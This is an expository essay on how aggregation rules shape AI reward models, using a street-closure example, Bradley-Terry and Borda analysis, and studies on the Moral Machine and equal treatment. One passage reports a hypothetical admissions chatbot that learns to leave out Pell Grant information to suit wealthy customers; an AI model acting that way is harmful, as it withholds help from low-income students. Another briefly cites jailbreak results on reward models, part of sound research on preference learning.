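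Another option is to change the rule. A loss based only on which outcome wins each majority vote ensures majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only this information violates Pareto optimality in some cases. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the outcomes that some weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. This rule satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality, but the weighted-average limit still applies. In the example with seven outcomes, the middle one wins all six of its contests, but no weights can put it first, so the rule gives first place to an extreme that wins five.

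### Adding slack to individual outcomes

Nasipuri and colleagues allow the score to depart from linearity where it has to. They add a separate number, which they call slack, to the score of each outcome:

$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)+\varepsilon_y.$$

In the three-point example, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so b comes first. With enough slack any ranking is possible, even with all the weights at zero, so they look for the smallest total that does the job. Their linear program minimises $\sum_y|\varepsilon_y|$, keeps every weight between −1 and 1, and requires

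$$r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y)-r_{\theta,\varepsilon}(y')\ge\eta$$

for every pair in which everyone, or a majority, prefers $y$ to $y'$. Here $\eta$ is a small margin. If the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, the method drops enough of the pairs to break it, but never a unanimous one. The total slack then measures how far the required ranking is from anything the features can express.

In the street example, a weight of 1 per day and a slack of 5.5 for C would give C 7.5 points and A 7. The method wouldn't choose this slack, because 60 of the 100 people prefer A. It would leave A on top and use a tiny slack to put C above D. Slack makes it possible for a compromise to come first, but whether it does depends on the requirements the slack has to satisfy.

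A more serious limitation is that the slack $\varepsilon_y$ exists only for responses that were in the data. A developer can apply the weights to any response whose features can be computed, but the method has no way to predict the slack for a new response. Since a language model mostly produces responses that nobody has compared, only the linear part is useful after training.

The solution with the least slack can have a poor linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one voter, who ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimising slack produces a slightly negative weight, which by itself gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight would get only two wrong but would need more slack. They therefore add a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong, and accept more total slack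 as a result.

They tested this second method on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model on a topic for deliberation. The test used 500 topics, 2,000 statements and 768 features per statement. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, while the new method, judged by its linear part alone, reversed 1.39%. They report this as a 16.12% reduction, but it is a fall of 16.12 percentage points.

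The improvement was much smaller when they compressed the same kind of data into fewer features:

| Features | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | All reversals, new method | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

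With 150 features the total fell by only about two points, and in the first three rows the new method reversed more unanimous preferences than the ordinary fit. The result for 768 features also needs some caution, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting. Four statements per topic impose at most three independent constraints on the weights, or 1,500 for 500 topics, and 768 adjustable weights can satisfy a large share of those without capturing anything general about what people like. A test on new topics would show how much of the improvement holds for them.

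### When people's own utilities are linear

There is a good reply to much of this. If each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of the features, then so is the mean:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i\cdot\phi(y)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i\Big)\cdot\phi(y).$$

A linear reward that uses the average of people's weights reproduces mean utility exactly, so it is sufficient for someone who wants the highest mean. It also satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone scores one outcome above another, the average does too. The violations of Pareto optimality that Ge and colleagues found come from fitting weights to pooled comparisons instead of averaging people's weights.

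*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) builds on this property. It points out that utilities need to be linear only in the chosen features, and that a designer can always add features until they are. In the street example, the residents' and traders' utilities are not linear in weekdays and weekend days, but they become linear with a third feature, equal to 1 if the street closes every day and 0 otherwise. The residents' weights are then 1.5, 3.5 and −4.5. The traders start from 10 and have weights of −4, −1.5 and 13, where the 13 is needed because the harm to them levels off as closures increase. Averaging over the 60 residents and 40 traders gives a starting value of 4 and weights of −0.7, 1.5 and 2.5. The resulting scores of 6 for A, 4 for B, 7 for C and 2.6 for D exactly match the mean utilities.

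If utilities are linear in the features, an outcome that is a weighted average of others is worth as much to each person as a lottery over those others with the $\lambda_j$ as probabilities. Plan C gives both groups a utility of 7. No lottery over A, B and D can do that, because the two groups' utilities add up to at most 10 under each of those plans. So if a description makes everyone's utility linear, C can't be a weighted average of the other plans, and the description must allow C to come first under some weights.

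But a linear reward cannot represent some egalitarian choices. Suppose each resident's utility is the number of car-free days, and each trader's is the number of days with cars. Plan A gives residents 7 and traders 0, plan B gives them 0 and 7, and a two-day closure gives them 2 and 5. The mean utilities are 4.2, 2.8 and 3.2, so a linear reward correctly puts A first for a town that wants the highest mean. A town that wants to help whoever fares worst would choose the two-day closure, where the minimum is 2 instead of 0. No linear reward can put that closure first. The minimum of several linear functions is generally not linear, and it can be highest at a middle option.

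Whether this is a real loss depends on what one thinks of lotteries. Wojtowicz and colleagues support weighted sums by citing a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, a society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. Everyone in the example is indifferent between the two-day closure and a lottery with a 2/7 chance of A and a 5/7 chance of B. On Harsanyi's assumptions the town must be indifferent too, so it can't prefer the closure to both A and B. An egalitarian can answer that the lottery is certain to leave one group with nothing, while the closure leaves both with something. Wojtowicz and colleagues accommodate concern for the worst off by maximising welfare subject to limits on harm. These limits apply to a person's average benefit over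 many decisions, so a loss in one decision can be made up in another.

Linear utilities also help a planner who knows only people's rankings and so can't calculate mean utility. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives worst-case bounds on how far the chosen outcome can fall short of the best mean utility. These bounds depend on the number of features but not on the number of people or outcomes.

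Some rules also fall between the mean and the minimum. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers one that subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the standard deviation of people's utilities from the mean. In the example with linear utilities, the standard deviation is 3.43 for both A and B, and 1.47 for the two-day closure. With $\alpha=1$, the closure scores 1.73, A scores 0.77 and B scores −0.63. The closure beats A whenever $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.51. The average of people's weights is enough to calculate the mean, but this rule also requires knowing how the weights vary from person to person.

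## When the data cannot tell one aggregation rule from another

If a town can choose only between plans A and B, its choice is weak evidence of which aggregation rule it follows. Plan A has the higher mean utility, 6 against 4. It also wins the majority vote by 60 to 40, and the Borda count gives the same tally when there are only two options. Only the highest-minimum rule gives a tie, because each plan leaves one group with a utility of 0.

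Majority and Borda had to agree here. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules that use only which of two outcomes each person prefers, if either, and not how strongly. May proved that majority rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every combination of votes has exactly one result, which may be a tie.
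- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
- Neutrality: if everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an outcome is winning or tied and one person moves towards it, it wins.

The proof can be written in the notation of Hansen's (2009) slides on May's paper, where a vote is 1 for $x$, −1 for $y$ and 0 for indifference. By anonymity, only the number of votes of each kind matters. Suppose there are as many 1s as −1s. Reversing every vote leaves these numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but by neutrality it must also reverse. The result must therefore be a tie. If one indifferent person then switches to $x$, $x$ wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as more people switch. Any majority for $x$ can arise this way, and the same argument works for $y$.

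Mean utility falls outside the theorem because it depends on how strongly people feel. It agrees with the majority on A and B only because the residents gain as much from A as the traders do from B. If B were worth 16 to each trader instead of 10, B's mean utility would be 6.4 and B would beat A, but the vote would still be 60 to 40.

### Adding plans to the list

The rules start to disagree when the town considers more plans:

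| Plans on the list | Highest mean utility | Highest minimum utility | Pairwise majority | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A (6, against 4) | Tie (0 each) | A (60 to 40) | A (60 points, against 40) |
| A, B, C | C (7, against 6 for A) | C (7, against 0 for A and B) | A (60 to 40 against each rival) | A (120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B) |
| A, B, C, D | C (7, against 6 for A) | C (7, against 2 for D) | A (60 to 40 against each rival) | C (200 points, against 180 for A, 120 for B and 100 for D) |

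Adding plan C distinguishes the two rules that use utilities from the two that use rankings. Adding plan D then distinguishes Borda count from majority, even though all 100 people prefer C to D and no rule would choose D. Under Borda count with three plans, C is 20 points behind A. Adding D gives C 100 more points, because everybody ranks C above D, but gives A only 60, so C moves 20 points ahead of A.

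A coarse description can undo this by shortening the list. When C and D share a cell and are equally common, mean utility and Borda count switch to A. Three of the four rules then choose A, although three choose C under the fine description. Someone who saw only the coarse results might conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters, or that the compromise has little support.

Even four fully described plans don't separate the mean from the minimum, because both rules rank C first. Separating them would take a plan that is better on average than C but less equal, such as one worth 9 to each resident and 5 to each trader. Its mean is 7.4 and its minimum is 5.

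### One answer from each person

One comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, because a tally only estimates the average probability that a person picks the first plan. A hundred probabilities of 0.5 have the same average as fifty 1s and fifty 0s. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two, because indifferent people would change their answer about half the time and committed people never would.

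*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, by Ge and colleagues, examines what so few answers can reveal when each person's utility is a private weighted sum of the features. Its central example can be restated in terms of street closures. In Northtown, people care only about weekends, and half want the street car-free while half want it open. In Southtown, people care only about weekdays and are split the same way. If each person answers one question, every pair of plans gets 50% in both towns, because either the two halves cancel out or nobody cares. But closing the street on Wednesdays would matter to nobody in Northtown and would divide Southtown in half. The plan's mean utility is 0 in both towns, so a rule that uses only the mean needs no further information, but a rule that penalises a wide spread of utilities does.

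Single answers can reveal the mean because of some simple geometry. Let $q$ be the difference between two outcomes' features, scaled to length 1, and let $b$ be 1 if the person picks the first outcome and 0 otherwise. A person with weights $\theta$ picks the first outcome whenever $q$ points within 90 degrees of $\theta$. If the questions cover all directions evenly, the sideways parts of these $q$ cancel out and their average points along $\theta$. Averaging over people then gives

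$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}[\,b\,q\,],$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of people's weights and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features $d$ (it is $1/\pi$ for two). With linear utilities, $\bar\theta$ is enough to calculate the mean utility of any outcome, including outcomes that nobody has compared.

Swapping the two outcomes in a question reverses the answer, so single answers show only how a population differs from its mirror image, in which everyone has the opposite preferences. Northtown and Southtown are each their own mirror image, so single answers cannot tell them apart.

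We can tell the two towns apart by asking each person two questions. The first is whether they would rather close the street on both Saturday and Wednesday or on neither. The second is whether they would rather close it on Saturday only or on Wednesday only. Each question still splits both towns in half, but people who answer "both" to the first question answer "Saturday" to the second in Northtown and "Wednesday" in Southtown. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, not just its spread.

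One graded comparison per person also identifies the whole distribution. In a graded comparison, a person says whether one outcome is better than another by more than some threshold. If people are asked whether closing on Wednesdays would be *much* better than not closing, nobody in Northtown says yes and half of Southtown does. The result holds for almost every threshold. The calculation breaks down at the exceptions, and Ge and colleagues leave open how many people a town would need when its threshold is close to one of them.

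Bounds are known for ordinary comparisons. To estimate the average weights to within an error $\varepsilon$, the number of people needed grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, so a description with twice as many features may need twice as many people. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many people if the town wants the mean, but about sixteen times as many if it also penalises spread. Estimating finer details of the distribution takes far more people. For the averages of products of three weights, the bound grows with the square of the number of features if each person answers three questions, and with the eleventh power if each answers two.

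### What the result assumes

These results rest on strong assumptions. Utilities must be linear in the features, and whoever asks the questions must be able to find a pair of outcomes that differ in any chosen direction. The four street plans offer only six pairs. A language model can write new responses on demand, but writing two that differ only in a chosen way is harder. Ge and colleagues list restricted sets of questions as an open problem.

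They also assume that everybody's weights have length 1. This is a convenient way to fix the scale, because multiplying all of a person's weights by ten doesn't change any of their choices. But it also determines how much each person counts. With the three features that make utilities on the street linear, the residents' weights have length 5.9 and the traders' have length 13.7. Scaling both to length 1 makes the traders count for less than half as much as before, relative to the residents. With plan B set to 0, the mean is now 0.73 for A and 0.62 for C, so the town closes the street all week. Counting weekend closures in hours instead of days would change the lengths, and could change the answer again. Single comparisons therefore identify the mean only under one particular way of comparing people, which depends on the units of the features.

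Without this sort of structure, comparisons don't reveal the mean at all. Halpern and colleagues show that this holds even with two responses, unless the chance of picking a response rises linearly with its advantage. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model. If 100 people each favour A over B by 0.41, about 60% of the answers favour A. The share is about the same if 60 people favour A by 10 and 40 favour B by 20, but the mean then favours B.

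Complete rankings don't help with this either. If both groups on the street valued C at 5 instead of 7, everyone would rank the four plans exactly as before, but A would have the highest mean. To learn whether C is a 5 or a 7, the town needs information about how strong people's preferences are. One source that Halpern and colleagues mention is response time, which requires no extra effort from respondents.

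### Borda count by default

Fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everybody's answers amounts to using Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extends this result to any "hidden context", its term for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model, such as who answered, what day it was or which instructions the annotators had. Hidden context is missing from the record of the judgment, so it can remain even when the outcomes are described perfectly.

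Write $p(y,y')$ for the share of answers that favour $y$ over $y'$ when people with different hidden contexts are mixed together. If every outcome can have its own score and there is no penalty on large scores, the best Bradley-Terry fit satisfies

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}=\sum_{y'\neq y}p(y,y')$$

for each outcome $y$. The left-hand side is the number of contests the model expects $y$ to win, and the right-hand side is the number it actually wins, counting shares of a contest. An outcome with more wins needs a higher score. With unlimited data and equally common pairs, the fitted order is therefore the Borda order, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds with a penalty on large scores.

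On the street, if people always pick the plan they prefer, C wins 40% of its comparisons with A, 60% with B and 100% with D. The fitted scores are 0.54 for C, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and −0.54 for D. With these scores, the model predicts that C wins 55.4% of its comparisons with A, 70.1% with B and 74.5% with D. Both sets of percentages add up to 200, as the formula requires, but the model predicts that most people prefer C to A, when 60 out of 100 prefer A.

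Borda count rewards wide acceptability, so this may look like good news for anyone who wants to find compromises. But Borda count rejects Plan A, which beats every rival head to head. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Condorcet thought such an option should win and considered Borda count flawed because it can reject one.

Neither view quite fits the street example, because Borda count doesn't choose C on account of its being worth 7 to everybody. If C were worth 5 to everybody, and D were worth 4.5 to each resident and 4 to each trader, mean utility would rank the options A, C, D, B. Majorities would rank every pair the same way, but Borda count would still put C first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted reward can contradict mean utility in this way even when every majority agrees with mean utility.

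They also give a formula that explains why. Borda count replaces each utility with its percentile, the share of outcomes that the person likes no better, and averages the percentiles over people. Echenique and Núñez's theory of compromise uses the same kind of share but maximises the smallest one. Percentiles reduce the influence of very strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the students who need it. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

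If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting each person's utility for every outcome by an independent random amount from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, the fitted order matches the order by mean utility. The residents and traders don't meet this condition, because whoever likes A dislikes B.

### The same people, different comparisons

Borda count also depends on which outcomes appear in the comparisons and how often. If the pairs are not equally common, the score of $y$ is its average share of wins against a rival drawn at random from the developer's sample. Suppose A, B and C are equally common among the sampled plans. C then comes first only if D makes up more than a seventh of the sample. If D is rarer, A comes first. An AMCE also averages over sampled rivals, which is one reason it can differ from what a majority prefers.

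Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the town words plan C in four slightly different ways, and people split evenly between the wordings, each version of C gets 350 points and A gets 360. Adding equally good variants therefore hurts the compromise, whereas adding a clearly worse one such as D helps it. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce near-duplicates all the time, since a model tends to give the same few answers in many wordings.

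Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of feature space, so that extra copies of a response change the result little. The guarantee requires people's preferences to change only gradually as the features change. If car-free days are the only feature, C and D have the same description, yet everybody prefers C to D. The remedy therefore needs a description fine enough to separate real differences from rewordings.

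Another common step in data processing changes the aggregation rule. When several annotators compare the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks outcomes by the number of majority contests they win. Plan A wins three contests, C two, D one and B none, so A replaces the compromise in first place even though the 100 people's answers are the same.

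Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is also open to strategic voting, in which people who know the rule misreport their preferences to change the result. If the 60 residents claim to prefer D to C, C drops from 200 points to 140, D rises to 160, and A wins with 180. A developer who sees only the answers cannot tell that the residents are feigning this preference.

### Estimating disagreement directly

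Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large $\sigma$. Another version estimates a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

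They tested both on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward avoiding harm. The training data did not show which instruction lay behind each comparison. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model did so for 52.4% of the prompts when trained only on helpfulness, 3.7% when trained only on harmlessness, and 25.1% when trained on both. The version with fixed score levels did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked responses by their average score. With the same answers and the same fitted model, changing the aggregation rule to rank responses by a score near the bottom of each one's range lowered the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

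The new models' results also indicated that something was missing. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

These estimates of disagreement assume that the two scores are drawn independently, as if one person judged $y$ and an unrelated person judged $y'$. Ge and colleagues don't make this assumption. With independent scores, a model can estimate a large $\sigma$ for a response whose results are closer to 50% than its mean would suggest. In Northtown and Southtown, where every comparison splits evenly, the model would fit the answers equally well with any values of $\sigma$.

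## Equal treatment and other compromises that single-case choices leave out

Estimating disagreement more carefully doesn't help if the questions never offered the compromise. The Moral Machine, a website on which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill, is a well-known example. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve. Either way it would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another, and the user clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

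The dilemmas varied along nine dimensions. Six described the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of the six character dimensions and one at random. The team then used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each dimension mattered.

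The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status, though less strongly. The preference for the young conflicts with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age.

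A user who agreed with the German commission could not choose equal treatment, because each click had to save one group and kill the other. Equal treatment is a natural compromise between people who would save the young and people who would save the old. Support for it can't be seen in the averages either. In the dilemmas about age, users saved the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, a gap of 49 percentage points. The same gap would appear if 49% of users always saved the young and 51% ignored age and chose on other grounds.

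### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose equality. Their first study had 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each of the nine dimensions except species. The study randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

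The group with two options gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. In the group with three options, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and only 2.1% wanted the car to favour one sex. If the two groups were alike, as random assignment should ensure, about 86% of the first group chose women only because equal treatment was not an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

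"Treat equally" might have appealed to people because it doesn't mention killing. In the second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

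In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features of the accident, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

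Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that their users could not explicitly say that a dimension should be ignored. But they point out that every dilemma varied at least two dimensions, so users who thought age irrelevant could always decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, they argue, age would have ranked last. They also see an advantage in measuring how much each consideration matters when it competes with others, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about each one in isolation.

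Their main criticism is that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's first study describe a trade-off and use the word "kill", while the third sounds entirely positive. The third could have been worded, just as accurately, as saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study's wording falls between these two versions of the third option, and on half of the questions it lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points.

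The reply also presents the team's previously unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could express equal treatment by putting it in the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's choices. Over 99% of the users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 people.

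Most of these users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving, the most common position was equality, which is consistent with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The two methods clearly differed only on social status, where users favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the sliders. The team concludes that users would probably be unhappy with a car that acted on the bias in their choices.

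On gender, fitness and status, the sliders support Bigman and Gray, even though the data come from Moral Machine users. Bigman and Gray's first study asked about general policies instead of single accidents, but the group with two options still reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern, so the third option changed the answers.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), 77.3% of participants chose equal treatment of young and old in the first study and 61.1% in the second. If 77.3% of the Moral Machine's users had ignored age, the gap between young and old could not have exceeded 23 points, and with 61.1% it could not have exceeded 39. The actual gap was 49. Perhaps the two groups differed, since the Moral Machine's users chose to take part and may not represent any country. Or perhaps some people who endorse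 equal treatment in general would still save the child in a particular accident.

Neither side's remaining evidence settles this. The sliders started at positions based on users' earlier choices, which may have biased the final positions towards those choices, even among users who moved the sliders. Bigman and Gray's third study also offered too few options. Someone who wanted the car to favour children but ignore gender and status could choose only between a car that considered all three and a car that considered none.

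### What "equal" can mean

"Treat equally" is also a coarse description. Paulo and his co-authors, including Bigman, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that certain facts about the victims must not influence the decision. This rules out some ways of deciding but doesn't determine what the car should do. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and the car can save her only by swerving into a man. Staying on course is impartial, because the woman would die whatever her sex, but it doesn't give the two an equal chance of surviving. Tossing a coin is impartial and does give them an equal chance. Alternating between staying and swerving is also impartial, as is always swerving to the right.

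To see whether people care about the difference, Paulo and colleagues replaced "treat equally" with a specific rule. Their 102 participants each answered nine questions, which combined three pairs of victims with three impartial rules:

| | Share choosing the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| **By rule** | |
| Stay on course | 76% |
| Choose at random | 67% |
| Alternate | 61% |
| **By pair of victims** | |
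| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Most people again preferred impartiality on gender and status, but 59% now chose to save the child. The sample is small, and the questions differ from Bigman and Gray's in more than one way, so the fall in support for impartiality on age, from 61% to 41%, may not be due to the specific rules alone. Still, the three rules lead to different deaths, and a question about equal treatment does not distinguish between them. If a government found that nearly everyone wanted equal treatment and programmed its cars to alternate, it would have picked the least popular of the three rules.

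Impartial rules can also fail badly if they are too simple. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Saving as many lives as possible requires swerving but doesn't determine the direction. A sensible rule combines this aim with impartiality by first discarding the option that kills both, then choosing at random between the other two.

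Some people want equal chances even when the groups differ in size. In three experiments on accidents that force a choice between one life and many, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians the same 50% chance of survival. Such a lottery is a compromise between the two groups, but people can't choose it if they are only asked which group should live.

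### Preferences about a whole rule

Offering more options would fix only some of these problems. Whether a car treats men and women equally depends on what it does across many accidents, so no single decision is equal or unequal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what we can learn from people's answers about single cases when those people care about this kind of pattern.

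In their model, a decision rule $F$ gives a decision for every case $x$. A person has several priorities, and each priority $j$ gives every rule a utility $u_j(F)$. One priority might be to save as many people as possible, another to treat men and women equally. A single-case comparison asks whether the decision in case $x$ should be $y$ or $y'$. To see what priority $j$ implies, take some rule $F$, change only its decision in case $x$, and compare the results:

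$$\Delta_j(F)=u_j(F^{y})-u_j(F^{y'}).$$

Here $F^{y}$ is the rule that gives $y$ in case $x$ and agrees with $F$ in every other case, and $F^{y'}$ is the same rule with $y'$ in place of $y$. A priority is perfectly separable if this difference is the same for every $F$, so what should happen in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar score models describe exactly those people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided.

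Equal treatment fails this condition. The following example has the same structure as one of theirs. In case 1 a man is in the car's path and a woman is to the side, and in case 2 they have swapped places. There are four possible rules:

| Case 1 | Case 2 | Who dies | Equal treatment | Share of cases in which the woman lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | The man, then the woman | 1 | ½ |
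| Swerve | Swerve | The woman, then the man | 1 | ½ |
| Stay | Swerve | The man both times | 0 | 1 |
| Swerve | Stay | The woman both times | 0 | 0 |

Staying on course in case 1 raises equal treatment from 0 to 1 if the car also stays on course in case 2, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the car swerves in case 2. Staying therefore increases equal treatment under half of the possible rules and reduces it by the same amount under the other half. Flanigan and Si call a priority with this property perfectly inseparable.

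Suppose someone gives equal treatment a weight of 0.9 and saving women a weight of 0.1. The first two rules are then worth $0.9+0.05=0.95$, always saving the woman is worth 0.1, and always saving the man is worth 0. When the person considers one case at a time, the arguments from equal treatment cancel out, so the slight preference for women tends to lead them to answer "stay" in case 1 and "swerve" in case 2. Fitting a model to these answers yields the rule that the car should always save women, which is close to the worst rule by this person's own standards.

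More data doesn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that adding a perfectly inseparable priority to a person's other priorities changes nothing in their answers to single-case comparisons except how noisy they are. The priority's weight could be anything from zero to just below one, even if the person answers every possible question any number of times and the researcher already suspects that the priority exists. In small examples like this one, their proofs cover three priorities:

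- Equal treatment: the rule decides alike in cases that differ only in a protected characteristic such as sex.
- Proportionality, when the groups should get equal shares: each group receives its target share of the benefits over all cases.
- Egalitarianism: nobody receives too little in the long run.

In some settings, these priorities are at least partly separable and leave some trace in the answers, but the trace can be misleading. Suppose the town with the car-free street has a spring grant and an autumn grant, and each must go to either the residents' or the traders' association. Somebody wants the money to match the population, with 60% for residents and 40% for traders. Flanigan and Si measure proportionality as the negative of the sum of the squared gaps between each group's actual and target share. One grant each scores −0.02, both grants to residents scores −0.32, and both to traders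 scores −0.72.

One person wants residents and traders to get one grant each, with one grant awarded in spring and the other in autumn. If traders will get the autumn grant, giving the spring grant to residents is better by 0.70 than giving it to traders. If residents will get the autumn grant, it is worse by 0.30. Averaged over the two possibilities, the person prefers residents for the spring grant by 0.20, and the same reasoning applies to the autumn grant. A model that treats the two grants as unrelated would therefore give both to residents.

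The results depend on the model's assumption that a person considering one case gives equal weight to everything the rule might do in the others. Real people may instead guess what it will do. Someone who expects traders to get the autumn grant will firmly support residents in spring, and a researcher who doesn't know about this guess may mistake that support for a preference for residents.

People may also choose a rule first and then apply it to every case, as Awad and colleagues suggest Moral Machine users could have done. A user who always kept the car on course would have treated men and women equally, and their answers would have shown this, though a researcher might read the pattern as a dislike of swerving. The proofs apply to people who judge each case separately, which presenting one dilemma at a time encourages.

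Bigman and Gray avoid the problem differently, by asking how cars should be programmed in general. Their options are whole rules, or at least large classes of them, so a person can choose equal treatment directly.

### Letting people say that they are undecided

Flanigan and Si also question the assumption that people always have an answer. They distinguish two ways of being undecided. A person is indifferent if no priority gives much reason to prefer either option, and conflicted if strong reasons on both sides are nearly balanced. For priorities that are perfectly separable, so that each difference $\Delta_j$ is a single number, they add up the reasons for each side separately:

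$$s^+=\sum_j\omega_j\max(\Delta_j,0),\qquad s^-=\sum_j\omega_j\max(-\Delta_j,0),$$

where $\omega_j$ is the weight of priority $j$. The person is indifferent if $s^++s^-$ is below some threshold. Above it, the person is conflicted if the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is small relative to their sum.

Suppose one pair of kidney patients gives $s^+=0.40$ and $s^-=0.35$, and another gives 0.05 and 0. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 for both pairs, so it predicts the same answers for both. But the first choice is agonising, while the second hardly matters. Someone looking for a compromise would want to tell these choices apart, because people can easily concede when they are indifferent.

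People show signs of conflict when they make these choices. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), each participant made three choices between kidney patients. One of them, choosing between 10 more years of life for a patient with a dependent and 20 more for a patient without, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 interviews they found signs in two or more of the three choices. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the interviewers picked comparisons they expected to be difficult.

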